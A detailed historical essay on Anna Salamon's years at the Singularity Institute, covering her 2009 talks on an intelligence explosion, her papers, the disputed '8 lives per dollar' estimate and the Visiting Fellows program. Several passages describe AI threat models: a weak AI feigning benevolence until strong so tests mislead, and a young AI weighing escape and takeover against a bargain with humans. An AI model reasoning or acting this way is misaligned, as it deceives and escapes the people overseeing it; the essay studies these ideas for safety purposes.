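# Anna Salamon at the Singularity Institute, 2008 to 2012

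## The Singularity Institute and Salamon's case for its work

Anna Salamon joined the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence as a researcher in 2008 and worked there until 2012, when she helped found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. The Singularity Institute was a small American nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, started it in 2000 with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had no connection with Singularity University, although people confused the two because of their names.

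The institute's staff thought that advanced AI posed an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Their reasoning started from the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. If AI systems can design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, machine intelligence may quickly far surpass human intelligence. The institute wanted such a process to start with what it called Friendly AI, highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people. It did not try to stop AI research. In a radio interview from about 2012, available in MIRI's *Philosophy Talk* transcript, Salamon said that halting technology was impossible and that the task was to steer it.

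A handful of paid staff did this work. They reached the public mainly through the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference whose speakers included people from well outside the institute's circle, and Less Wrong, a discussion site on rationality. Less Wrong opened in 2009, largely around Yudkowsky's essays, and the institute drew many of its recruits from the site.

Salamon came to the institute from outside AI. She had studied philosophy of science and worked as a researcher at NASA. In the radio interview, she recalled having a spare thousand dollars as a graduate student and looking for the charity that would save the most lives with it. She expected to choose aid to Africa but decided on work addressing the risks of future technology. She was a research fellow by October 2009 and still held that title at the time of the interview. After 2012 she led CFAR. *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar,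 2016) lists her as its executive director and cofounder, and MIRI's *Anna Salamon* page gives her later titles as director at MIRI and president of CFAR.

### The four claims of the 2009 talk

Salamon made her fullest public case for the institute's concern on 3 October 2009, when she opened that year's Summit in New York with a talk titled "Shaping the intelligence explosion". The New Atlantis reported that she also closed the conference, with a rough calculation of what work on the problem is worth. The surviving transcript of the opening talk is garbled in places, but Wood's *Shaping the intelligence explosion* (2009) summarised it the same day, and the two records agree on its four claims.

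Salamon left aside the question of when human-level AI would arrive, and she did not rely on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she compared her method to rerunning the history of life. The details would differ each time, but eyes and ways of storing energy would probably reappear because they are useful in so many circumstances. She was looking for similar features that most powerful AIs would share, whatever their design.

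Salamon first claimed that intelligence can radically transform the world. Whatever an agent wants, the current world is unlikely to be the best arrangement for it, and a smarter agent can think of better arrangements and find more ways to reach them. Matter, energy and space are useful for nearly any goal, but they are finite, so using them for one purpose leaves less for others. General abilities are also useful for many goals. Education, for example, helps both a child who wants to be a doctor and one who wants to be a chemist. Salamon argued that a sufficiently capable agent's best investment of this sort is to build still more intelligence that shares its goals. She did not think humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, and quoted Michael Vassar, the institute's president: "Humans are the stupidest a system could be, and still be generally intelligent". Her reasoning was that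 evolution raised intelligence by blind trial and error until culture could take over, and humans appeared at that point.

She then claimed that an intelligence explosion may be sudden. The first digital mind would be hard to build, but it could then be copied like any other file, and if the software ran on ordinary computers there could soon be billions of copies. Raising and educating a human takes about twenty years, whereas programmers could edit a digital mind, test the change in minutes and keep whichever version did best, with each improvement helping to produce the next.

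In *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), an extended abstract, Salamon and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the same reasons more carefully and added some economic history. In early prehistory, they wrote, the human economy took about a million years to grow enough to feed another million people at subsistence level. After the invention of agriculture it took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. They granted that these earlier accelerations do not show that AI will bring another, only that growth need not stay at its present pace.

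All this explains how an explosion could be fast, but it is much weaker evidence that one would be, because it doesn't establish how quickly each further improvement gets harder to find. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, later made a related objection to Bostrom's longer treatment of the subject, finding that many of its supposed arguments plausibly described rapid improvement but gave little reason to expect it. The talk's wording, "may be sudden", is consistent with this objection, but Salamon and Bostrom's statement that slower scenarios make up a "comparatively small" part of the range is harder to defend.

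The talk's urgency came from Salamon's claim that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill us and destroy practically everything we care about. She argued that most ways of rearranging people, or the air and land they depend on, would kill them, and that most goals have some better use for the matter we are made of. She also responded to several reasons for hope. An AI might keep humans as trading partners, but it could probably design better partners out of the same material. It might ignore us as we ignore ants, but humans have left less and less of nature alone as they found more uses for it. It might preserve our culture, but programmers who inherit tangled old code often throw it away and start again.

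Finally, she claimed that a controlled intelligence explosion could save us, and that this was difficult but worth the effort. She argued that the process had to be controlled at the design stage, because trying to steer it later would be like trying to direct an atomic bomb halfway through its detonation. She thought that a well-designed system would then keep its goals on its own. Someone who does not want to kill people will refuse a pill that would make him want to, and an AI that valued human welfare would have the same reason not to rewrite its goals. On the radio she drew the encouraging conclusion that the world need not agree on anything, so long as the team that builds the first superintelligence gets it right.

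That conclusion depends on one team winning. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a small group with a single system could outgrow the rest of the world in this way. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, counts him among the best-informed critics. If Hanson is right and many systems advance together, a good design for the first one does much less to determine the outcome.

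### From possible goals to actual goals

The third claim is the weakest step in the argument. Salamon pictured a vast space of possible minds in which human minds occupy a single dot. She said that speaking of "AI" as one kind of thing is like speaking of all the animals that are not starfish. Most goals in such a space plausibly leave no room for people, but the conclusion is about the AI that somebody will actually build, and engineers do not pick designs at random. They build bridges even though most possible arrangements of steel are not bridges. Salamon herself used the example of a bridge builder to support her last claim, arguing that one need not predict every possible structure, only make one that is predictable. The same observation counts against her move from "most goals" to "the goals an AI would have".

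Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who spoke at the same Summit, raised a broader objection a year later. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel (2010) complained that he had never found a clear logical argument for the institute's view in print, so he reconstructed one, beginning with the premise that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. He thought the reconstructed argument was coherent but did not accept its premises.

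Salamon's later arguments were better than the appeal to a random draw. In the January 2011 abstract, she and Bostrom gave two reasons why the first self-improving AI might have "somewhat haphazard" goals. Developers could get useful behaviour out of an early system by giving it any of many stand-in goals. And a weak AI with almost any goal would have reason to act benevolently until it was strong, so good behaviour in testing would not show which goal it had. On the radio she said that building a superintelligence with our goals is a substantially harder technical problem than building one with arbitrary goals. It might therefore come second even if everyone wanted it first, much as nobody should expect the first bomb ever made to explode in the shape of an elephant. She also offered human evolution as a precedent. Evolution shaped humans to spread their genes by giving them a taste for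 sweet things and for sex, but once they were clever enough, they invented artificial flavours and birth control.

These are real reasons for worry, and none of them relies on counting possible minds. But they support a more modest conclusion than the talk's. An AI's goals may plausibly be haphazard, but it doesn't follow that the AI would kill everyone unless goals that miss the target slightly are about as deadly as goals that miss it completely. Salamon thought they were, arguing that human values are intricate and that nothing else is likely to share them by accident. This is a reason to doubt an accidental match, but a much weaker reason to doubt a rough match that somebody was trying to achieve.

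The worry takes a different form if the first AIs are working copies of a human brain, an approach Anders Sandberg discussed in the talk directly after Salamon's. According to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), Sandberg pointed out that such a copy would carry over a particular person's personality. Its values would be human, though they might be bad.

Salamon put the odds of avoiding catastrophe at 40% when asked on the radio. She called this a made-up number "with thought behind it" and said many of her colleagues would find it absurdly optimistic.

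Wood and the reporter for Popular Science both repeated Salamon's warning about AIs whose goals differ from ours, but neither asked whether AIs that could have such goals would in fact have them. The reporter took her message to be that superhuman AI is "inevitable and dangerous" and needs more care than nuclear weapons, then finished with jokes about a robot overlord who plays beer pong. The blogger for The New Atlantis, a journal critical of such futurism, considered it a "fairly standard" speech on promise and peril. Razib Khan, writing in *Singularity Summit 2009*, already knew Salamon and the institute's work and found little surprising. Khan's main criticism was that she hurried at the end. The transcript supports this, since the part on what people could do is only a few phrases about moral psychology and theoretical computer science.

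### Research papers

Salamon's papers from these years are short, and she wrote all of them with others. They are more cautious than the talk.

In July 2009, Rayhawk, Salamon, Thomas McCabe, Michael Anissimov and Rolf Nelson presented a web tool called The Uncertain Future in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, a paper given at a European conference on computing and philosophy. They objected that well-known futurists tend to tell one vivid story and attach no probabilities to it. The tool instead asked users for separate probability distributions for questions such as how long Moore's law will last, how much computation it takes to model a brain, and whether a nuclear war will interrupt research. It then combined the answers into a forecast of when human-level AI might arrive. Many users found that they had given the future they thought most likely a probability of less than half. The paper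 supports none of the four claims directly. It deals with timing, which the talk left out, and warns against confidence in any single scenario, presumably including a sudden explosion.

The 2010 paper is more closely related to the talk. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) asked whether general intelligence follows from a few simple principles, as much of physics does, or is a collection of special tricks. As evidence for simple principles, they cited the correlation between brain size and intelligence, within and across species, which suggests that evolution could increase intelligence by adding more of the same tissue. They also noted that complex learning evolved separately in octopus-like animals, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. As evidence against simple principles, they cited the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method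 does better than others in every possible world, so some of our success must come from being tuned to this one. They concluded that the evidence weakly favours simple principles, and called it "extremely preliminary".

The question is important because Salamon's warning that an intelligence explosion could be sudden and her hope that it could be controlled are both more plausible if intelligence is simple. In that case, a breakthrough could come with little warning and an explosion could be abrupt, but people might also understand their designs well enough to show that they are safe. If intelligence is a heap of tricks, progress should be gradual, and the resulting systems should be too complicated to prove safe or control in advance.

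In 2011 Salamon gave a talk on risk-averse AI, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, at a conference on artificial general intelligence. The conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, lists Carl Shulman, another researcher at the institute, as its only author. Salamon told the audience that the work was joint but "mostly his".

The talk begins with a young AI whose goals are alien to ours. It can try to escape, with an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down, or it can cooperate for a promised reward. If it values the universe at 1 and being shut down at 0, escape is worth 0.8 to it, and it will cooperate if it values a guaranteed reward at more than that. Whether a modest reward can be worth so much depends on what the AI wants. If it wants a fixed number of copies of some genome, and a trillionth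 of the universe would hold them all, it will prefer a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole universe. If it wants enough copies to fill the universe, it will prefer the gamble.

Shulman and Salamon thought that most goals would make an AI averse to risk in this sense, so people might be able to bargain with it. The idea qualifies the claim that an uncontrolled explosion would kill us, because under such a bargain an AI with no use for humans would still leave them alone. Salamon acknowledged that the AI has to trust people to keep their promise, and that once it is nearly certain of winning, people have no bargain left to offer it, and she did not recommend relying on the idea.

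*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) has since argued for the proposal, recommending that present-day systems be trained to have such preferences. In its main example, an AI with a 50% chance of a successful takeover would accept a payment worth $394 instead of attempting one, if it put its chance of being paid at 51%.

The last of these papers was a survey, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which Salamon wrote with Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director. It grew out of the abstract with Bostrom. Muehlhauser announced it on Less Wrong in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon*, and a preprint followed in March 2012. It restates the whole case and brings back the question of timing, arguing that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. Its wording on the central danger is milder than in 2009: an uncontrolled explosion "could" destroy everything we value.

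*Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), the academic volume in which the survey appeared, printed a reply by Hanson directly after it. Hanson argued that the trouble Muehlhauser and Salamon describe has little to do with AI as such, because descendants have always drifted away from their ancestors' values and faster change only means that people live to see more of it. The comparison works well for copies of human brains, which would start with human values and drift from there, but less well for a machine designed from scratch, because its builders would first have to put those values in.

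## Estimating how many lives AI risk work could save

Salamon closed the October 2009 Summit with a second talk, "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation". She assigned rough probabilities to the claims in her opening talk, multiplied them, and estimated how many lives a listener might save by spending half a day or a hundred dollars on the problem.

She spent much of the talk on how people make decisions. According to The New Atlantis (2009), she said that people tend to act from roles rather than goals. Her example was people who spend four years in medical school because the role of doctor seems important to them, without even basic research comparing salaries. She recommended writing down estimates and using them to choose. The journal's blogger called this a "strangely long wind-up" and asked whether Salamon thought she had invented utilitarianism.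 A listener who had worked on similar questions for AI systems liked it better, and in the Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* described the subject as how much time to spend thinking about what to think about.

Salamon advised writing such estimates down even when they are inaccurate, but not trusting them. She said of her own, "Don't trust this calculation too much." If a rough figure suggests that the stakes are high, the next step is to recalculate more carefully. This advice is sensible because other people can check the parts of a written estimate. And if a crude estimate suggests that one cause might do a thousand times as much good as another, a week spent checking it is a small loss compared with a mistake.

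### From four probabilities to 800 lives

Will Pearson, a Less Wrong reader, listed the four probabilities behind Salamon's estimate in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*. She gave an 80% chance that someone builds AI before humanity dies out in some other way, and an 80% chance that AI without safeguards would kill us. She put the chance that people create safeguards at 40%, and the chance that current work makes the difference at 30%.

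The first two figures multiply to 0.64, the chance that AI arrives and would be fatal without safeguards. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 0.256, the chance that AI arrives and only safeguards keep it from being fatal. Multiplying by the last factor gives 0.0768, the chance that today's work saves everyone, which Salamon gave as about 7%.

The blogger for The New Atlantis guessed that the 7% was the risk from AI, "a 7 percent chance of the world ending". Salamon's inputs imply a much larger risk. She used an 80% chance that AI arrives, a 60% chance that people fail to create safeguards, and an 80% chance that AI without safeguards kills us, which multiply to about a 38% chance of catastrophe.

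She then multiplied the 7% by the 7 billion people alive, which gives roughly 500 million lives. This is an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the calculation, the work has a 7% chance of saving all 7 billion people and otherwise saves nobody.

Finally, she divided the lives by the effort and got "something like 800 lives" for each half day of time, and the same for each $100 of funding, or 8 lives per dollar. She made the same point on her slide. A reader copied out her wording, from about twelve and a half minutes into the video, in a comment on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011).

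Saving 500 million lives at 8 lives per dollar would cost about $60 million to $70 million. This total is inferred from her result, and she is not known to have stated it. The two rates also imply that half a day of work is worth $100, or about $50,000 for a year of 250 working days. That is close to what the institute paid. In February 2011 its staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000. Taken literally, the rates mean that a listener who could earn more than $100 in half a day would save more lives by working and donating the money than by volunteering.

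The staff also told GiveWell that the institute's total expenses were around $500,000 a year. At that rate, $60 million would last 120 years. So either the "current work" in Salamon's last factor covered a whole field's efforts over many years, or she assumed that the institute would grow a great deal.

### What the multiplication requires

Multiplying these probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is conditional on those before it. The 40% for safeguards must be the chance that people manage them in a world where AI arrives and would be deadly without them, which may be lower than the chance in general. Suppose people always succeed when AI would have been harmless anyway, but only a quarter of the time when it is dangerous. With Salamon's 80% chance of danger, they succeed 40% of the time overall. The calculation should use 25% rather than 40%, which lowers the product from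 7.7% to 4.8%.

The last factor is even harder to estimate. Current work saves lives only if nobody would have created adequate safeguards without it. If researchers twenty years later would have found the same methods in time, the early work saved no lives.

Pearson accepted Salamon's numbers for a scenario in which intelligence turns out to be conceptually clean and its development is fast, which he gave a 20% chance. He gave a 60% chance to a scenario in which intelligence is messy and progress is slow, and for that scenario he lowered three of her four inputs by ten percentage points each.

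| Step | Salamon | Product so far | Pearson, messy AI | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds AI | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| AI without safeguards kills us | 80% | 64% | 80% | 56% |
| People manage safeguards | 40% | 25.6% | 30% | 16.8% |
| Current work makes the difference | 30% | 7.7% | 20% | 3.4% |

These small changes cut the product by more than half, and at the same cost, 8 lives per dollar becomes about 3.5. Nobody can confidently say whether the chance of managing safeguards is 40% or 30%, so the difference between 8 and 3.5 is well within the method's error.

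Pearson's greater concern was that work which helps if intelligence is clean might do harm if it is messy. If the institute worked only on clean designs and discouraged other research, it could make a dangerous messy AI more likely, and donations to it might then lead to more deaths. Salamon's calculation can't account for work that does harm, because it multiplies four probabilities and the product can never be negative. Pearson concluded that it would be most useful to find out whether intelligence is clean or messy, the question that Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár addressed in their 2010 paper. One commenter defended the institute's choice, arguing that most academics already worked on messy AI, so extra effort would do more on the clean kind.

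Other readers disliked the whole exercise. One called a statement such as "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" "entirely devoid of content". Another had built a calculator that used Salamon's numbers as defaults, and reported that almost any research on existential risk showed huge returns in it. If so, the method may help show that existential risk deserves attention, but it does much less to show that work on AI deserves money more than work on pandemics or nuclear war.

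### The value of the next dollar

Even if all the inputs are right, 8 lives per dollar is an average over the whole $60 million or so. A donor needs to know how many lives the next dollar will save. It may save fewer than the average if the best projects already have money, or more if a neglected field is just getting started.

Participants in the institute's 2011 minicamp, a short residential course in rationality, tried to estimate how much each dollar spent on AI risk work would reduce the risk. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* sets out their model. It assumes that one researcher, drawn at random from everyone in the field, has the insight that leads to AI, and that humanity survives only if that researcher takes safety seriously. The participants put the risk from AI at 10% and guessed that a hundred good papers in the right journals would persuade 30% of researchers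 to take safety seriously. At $100,000 each, the papers would cost $10 million and reduce the risk by three percentage points, or three chances in a billion per dollar.

The post miscalculates this as "a little over two expected lives saved per dollar", counting only people now alive. Three billionths of 7 billion is 21, so the model's estimate was more than twice Salamon's figure. That estimate is also still an average over the first hundred papers.

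The post's author was "instantly suspicious" of so large a result but could not find a reason to reduce it by the further factor of a thousand that would make it unremarkable. Commenters gave several reasons to lower it. Yudkowsky objected that a researcher who cares about safety does not necessarily know how to build a safe AI, and that if one researcher gives up a dangerous project, the next will carry on. He thought this kind of persuasion would gain only a little time. Another commenter argued that competition favours reckless projects, so the first to succeed is more likely to be reckless than one picked at random. They also thought that similar assumptions inflated estimates of the institute's own chances of building a safe AI. A third stressed that a couple of participants had drafted the model and that the institute did not endorse it.

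These objections are all about the model's structure, so more careful guesses at the 10% and the 30% would not have answered any of them. The same is true of Salamon's calculation. Arguing about whether a probability should be 30% or 40% is easier than noticing that a step is missing.

### The 2011 dispute

Salamon's figure drew more attention in the summer of 2011, when the institute was asking for $125,000 that major donors had promised to match. In the comments on the appeal, Peter Wildeford called 8 lives per dollar "an awful, awful lot" and said his money would go to the institute if the claim was true. Another reader thought a back-of-the-envelope calculation with such a result was probably wrong.

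Jacob Steinhardt, later a machine-learning researcher, gave the most detailed argument for doubting the estimate. He said that a figure like 8 lives per dollar should seem very unlikely before one looks at the argument, so believing it would take a great deal of evidence. He also argued that people who habitually accept sketchy arguments for extreme conclusions will usually be wrong, so anyone who accepts this one needs a reason to think it differs from the rest. He meant no offence to Salamon and looked forward to reading the paper once she had written it.

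Vladimir Nesov, a regular on the site, replied that estimation is the best we have. He argued that rigorous evidence of a danger may not arrive in advance, and that someone who avoids every uncertain action with huge consequences will certainly miss the ones that would have worked. Steinhardt answered that he would gladly take many such gambles if many were available. But he thought that all the existential risk research money could buy might reduce the total risk by only about 1%. Even that could be a gross overestimate, he said, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. He trusted human judgement somewhat more for probabilities around 5%.

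Paul Christiano, later a leading AI alignment researcher, did not share Steinhardt's starting point. He could imagine many worlds in which small amounts of money have disproportionate effects, and such worlds did not seem especially unlikely to him. He agreed that claims of unusual effectiveness deserve suspicion but wanted it spelled out so that people could see how strongly it applied in this case. He also doubted that Steinhardt could be 97% confident that people have so little control over the future. He added that none of this was an argument for supporting the institute in particular.

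Steinhardt's 1% does not by itself refute the calculation, because 1% of 7 billion people is 70 million. Even at a cost of a billion dollars, the work would save lives for about $14 each. His stronger point is that nobody can tell just by thinking whether the effect is 1% or a thousand times smaller, and the answer depends on which it is. Christiano and Nesov showed that this uncertainty is no reason to ignore the problem, but not that Salamon's figure was close to correct.

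In a comment on the Singularity Institute's 2011 appeal, steven0461 converted the claim of 8 lives saved per dollar back into a probability. With 7 billion people alive, it meant that each dollar had a one-in-a-billion chance of averting human extinction. Doubling the institute's budget for a year would then have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting it, if the extra money did as much good as the existing money. He had not watched the talk, but the figure did not sound "obviously crazy" to him. He would not, however, credit an organisation with so much merely because it claimed to be reducing the risk. Another commenter had reached similar estimates and doubted that any credible method could give a result ten times lower.

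Put this way, the claim is less startling, but the donor was still betting on a one-in-a-billion chance. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell would not fund tiny chances of vast benefit. Yet the same calculation gives the whole effort a 7% chance of success. Steinhardt admitted that this confused him. A small contribution to something that could succeed seemed different to him from a small contribution to something that almost certainly could not, even if the donor's share of the effect was equally small in both cases.

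All these figures count only people now alive. Salamon mentioned "all potential progeny" in her opening talk but left them out of the closing calculation. Including them would make the result far larger. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes a summary of Bostrom's estimate that 10^52 future lives of a hundred years each are possible, if people master travel between solar systems and learn to emulate brains in computers. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being correct, a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction is worth 10^41 lives. At that scale, almost any probability above zero justifies almost any expense. Salamon's narrower count is easier to defend because it doesn't require a view about the value of people who do not yet exist.

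The listener from the Foresight Institute argued for adding the welfare of future AIs to the sum, because they might be at least as sentient as humans. The listener agreed with Salamon's conclusion but understood it to mean that people should put far more effort into AI. He or she even found in the Singularity Institute's talks an argument for using AI without delay, since humans make such poor decisions, though the institute's staff were not calling for that.

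### "8 lives per dollar" and Salamon's revision

In September 2013 the critic Alexander Kruel listed the figure among numbers connected with the institute, which by then had become MIRI. He gave it as "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" and attributed it to Salamon. It came up again in January 2014 in the comments on Steinhardt's *Another Critique of Effective Altruism*. Steinhardt complained that members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, made overconfident claims after too little research. He wrote that when challenged, they tended to answer that "estimation is the best we have", which ended the conversation when they could have read about the subject.

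Steinhardt's examples came from ordinary charity. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer had claimed that $200 could save a life, and by 2011 that number was clearly far too low. GiveWell's estimate for a charity that distributes mosquito nets rose from $1,600, and a commenter quoted a later version of about $3,400. These estimates changed a lot even though they concerned existing programmes with measurable results, and Salamon had no comparable results to use in correcting hers.

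Carl Shulman, her collaborator on risk-averse AI, defended explicit estimates. He argued that critics can challenge each assumption in a numerical estimate separately, whereas a list of pros and cons can be vague about how much each one counts. Donors have to compare charities anyway, and being vague only hides the comparison. This is a good reason to write the calculation down, as Salamon had recommended, but it doesn't justify relying on the result.

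A commenter cited Kruel's line as another example of overconfidence, and an argument followed about what Salamon had meant. Her defenders said that she had estimated the value of making advanced AI turn out well, and that the institute's research was only one possible way to do that, so a dollar given to the institute would not necessarily save 8 lives. Her critics replied that she had said "per $100 of funding" and put it on a slide. One called the calculation a "travesty" of an estimate and asked whether this was what CFAR taught for $1,000 a day.

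Kruel's wording was more specific than Salamon's calculation supports, because a total of $60 million or more fits a whole field much better than an institute that spent $500,000 a year. But a listener could easily have understood her as Kruel did, since she worked for the institute and, The New Atlantis reported, ended by asking people to fund it along with AI research. Pearson, who was sympathetic, also took the 7% to be the chance that the institute's own work would save the world.

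Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, objected that Kruel had left out Salamon's warning not to trust the calculation. But he also quoted her next remarks, in which she said that she had discussed the estimate with many people and that "the bargain seems robust". She said a slower intelligence explosion might make the result about ten times lower, but it would still be an extraordinary amount of good for a little money or time. Muehlhauser did not think the estimate was "anywhere near that robust".

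Salamon was right in the sense that her conclusion holds even if her probabilities are much too high. If each of the four is cut to a tenth, their product falls ten-thousandfold and the cost of saving a life rises to about $1,250, which is still less than half of GiveWell's $3,400. The conclusion holds because the estimate starts from 7 billion lives. But it would fail if the work had no effect or made a dangerous AI more likely, which were the possibilities Pearson and Steinhardt had raised. Discussing the numbers with many people does little to rule out these possibilities if those people all accept the same model.

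Salamon replied in the same discussion that she agreed with Muehlhauser and that the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009. She gave no new figure, but said her estimate of what a donation to AI risk work achieves was now "lower (though still high)", and she would no longer call any particular calculation robust. One of her defenders described this as a retraction, though she still thought such donations did a great deal of good.

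## Recruiting and hosting the Visiting Fellows

The Singularity Institute took summer interns in 2008, and in June 2009 it began the Visiting Fellows program, which brought volunteers to a shared house in the San Francisco Bay Area for weeks or months. Salamon wrote the calls for applicants and screened the replies.

### Salamon's calls for volunteers

Salamon posted her first call, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, on Less Wrong in the spring of 2009 (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation). The new site had temporarily banned discussion of AI, but she claimed an exemption because students would soon be making summer plans. She was not yet certain there would be a summer program.

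Applicants had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk. They also needed at least one strength from a long list, which included brilliance at mathematics or philosophy, a record of academic papers, skill with people, a knack for getting mundane things done reliably, and unusual competence in an area the institute didn't yet realise it needed. Salamon said she would give special consideration to promising young people but was mostly looking for older ones with "actual past success". To apply, people only had to send her an informal email with their reasons and some evidence of their skills.

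She also recruited in person. Mike Blume was a doctoral student in particle physics at Santa Barbara who had found Less Wrong through Yudkowsky's essays. Salamon proposed a meetup there while passing through, and the next day she argued to him that a 0.1% chance of preventing billions of deaths was worth as much as saving millions of people for certain. Blume asked his department for a leave of absence, from which he never returned, and moved to Santa Clara, where 15 Less Wrong readers spent that summer in a large house.

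In December 2009 Salamon opened the program to applicants year-round. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* offered room, board and, if needed, airfare, but no stipend. One reader pointed out that a month without salary would be hard to manage. The list of useful traits now included management experience, extraversion, a legal background and "cognitive diversity", meaning any difference from the typical Less Wrong reader that might help someone notice what the others missed. Thomas McCabe, who co-wrote the Uncertain Future paper, forwarded the text to an older mailing list as *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, so it reached some people beyond Less Wrong.

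Much of the December call was addressed to people who doubted that they were good enough. Salamon wrote that several brilliant people had held back from contacting the institute for this reason, and that "that kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it". She told them to apply and let the institute decide whether to turn them down. She argued that losing a capable person would be much worse than reading one more application. A rough estimate supports her argument. If an application takes ten minutes to read and only one hesitant applicant in fifty is worth having, finding that person takes about eight hours.

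She wanted to hear even from people who could not come. Coordinated groups get more done, she wrote, and in her experience people chose much better ways of reducing existential risk when they talked their plans over with others. When an 18-year-old who had dropped out of high school asked which skills to develop, she told him to email her and not to rely on general advice, then gave some anyway for the benefit of other readers:

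1. Work on rationality, which meant weighing evidence fairly despite strong emotions and then acting on the conclusions. She warned that acting on them is an asset only for people who reason well, and that for most people it can be dangerous.
2. Learn mathematics, physics, programming or possibly analytic philosophy, because they teach useful habits of thought. Programming also earns money.
3. Learn to deal with people, including tutoring, sales, management and making friends.
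4. Learn to keep track of details and finish things reliably, and exercise regularly.

Only the second item is technical. The advice suits someone who will join a small organisation and do whatever it needs, which is much like what the fellows ended up doing.

### Discouraged and unanswered applicants

The institute had caused some of the timidity itself. Its website still had a page for would-be programmers, written around 2002, in which Yudkowsky warned that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough to build Friendly AI. One reader of the December call said the page "smacked of 'only the cool kids can play with us'". Another had concluded from it that the institute needed only donors and programmers, and had applied only after people there gave a different impression. Yudkowsky answered that the page described the final programming team, not everyone who might work for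 the institute. He agreed that it needed updating, and added that Salamon could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could.

Salamon's informal process could leave applicants waiting for a reply. Nineteen people wrote to her in the first days after the December call. She apologised for not having answered many of them and estimated that a first reply would take one to three days. One applicant who wrote on 10 January later asked publicly whether the email had arrived. These are only a few complaints, and she was handling the correspondence alongside her research. But her argument for applying depends on somebody reading each message, and a person who already feels inadequate may well interpret silence as rejection.

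The call of 19 May 2010, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, was more urgent. It offered stays of a week to three months with flights, room and board paid, and described the institute's work as "the world's most important task". Salamon wrote that so few people were working to avert human extinction that one more could plausibly make the difference. This time she asked first for people with start-up experience who could create useful projects for themselves in an unstructured environment. She also wanted people who tended to win mathematics competitions. A commenter who had taught such students objected that they often tackle only the problems they are confident of solving.

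Another reader asked for a defence of the claim about the most important task. A supporter of the institute replied that nobody else was taking responsibility for the problem. The reader then argued that the effects of such work are too hard to predict. If the institute's warnings prevented small AI accidents, people might grow complacent and let a large one happen, whereas an early "AI Chernobyl" would have pushed governments to regulate. A problem's neglect is a good reason to want more people working on it, but it doesn't show that their work will do more good than harm.

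### Life and work at the house

Henrik Jonsson, a software developer from Sweden, spent five weeks of his holiday at the house in the summer of 2009. He had worried that he would not be talented enough. He worked on the Singularity Summit website and on The Uncertain Future, the forecasting tool that Salamon and her colleagues presented that July. He also helped Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton with papers. Shulman and Jonsson presented one of these, "Machine Ethics and Superintelligence", at a computing and philosophy conference in October. Jonsson returned that autumn to look for a programming job in the Bay Area, partly so that he could donate from his salary. His main regret was having read the site for so long before getting in touch.

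Kaj Sotala arrived in April 2010 and kept a public diary. *Travel diary, days 38-47* includes his interview with Blume, a fellow who found his role by trial and error. Blume had enjoyed helping with an economics paper in his first summer, but decided that others were far more productive at writing papers. He then took over the computers, setting up a private copy of Less Wrong for internal discussion and a network for people working elsewhere. By the time of the interview, he was an intern at a start-up run by Rolf Nelson, a donor to the institute, and hoped to find a steady programming job that would pay for two or three full-time interns' food and housing.

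Blume liked living there. There was always someone around who knew about whatever he wanted to learn, and one pot of food could feed ten people. When he arrived, the house had one car, a manual that only Salamon could drive, so he learned to drive at 24.

Sotala said that fellows were mostly free to do what they wanted, and that he and some others had found this hard, though he came to prefer it. In the spring of 2010 the house got a points system. Fellows still chose their own projects, but the points indicated which ones would be most valuable. Sotala also ended up helping Yudkowsky write, which had not been planned. Yudkowsky was stuck on his book about rationality and came to the house to see whether he would write faster with people watching. He broke his daily writing record with Sotala beside him, so Sotala kept going back.

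A fellow who stayed for a month around the 2010 Summit called the institute a "startup think-tank" where he did whatever was needed each week. He helped with a grant application and with preparations for the Summit, proofread other people's writing and taught someone to program in C. He also drafted a paper applying Goodhart's law to AI. The law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control, as happens when a central bank tries to exploit the link between inflation and unemployment. The paper argued that AIs face a version of this problem and that it gets worse as they become more powerful.

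The most theoretical projects concerned decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from their own existence as observers. The December call described this as work on "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". Other fellows wrote Less Wrong posts and improved the site's wiki. A visitor who came for two weeks said being in the house made writing a post feel like a worthwhile use of time.

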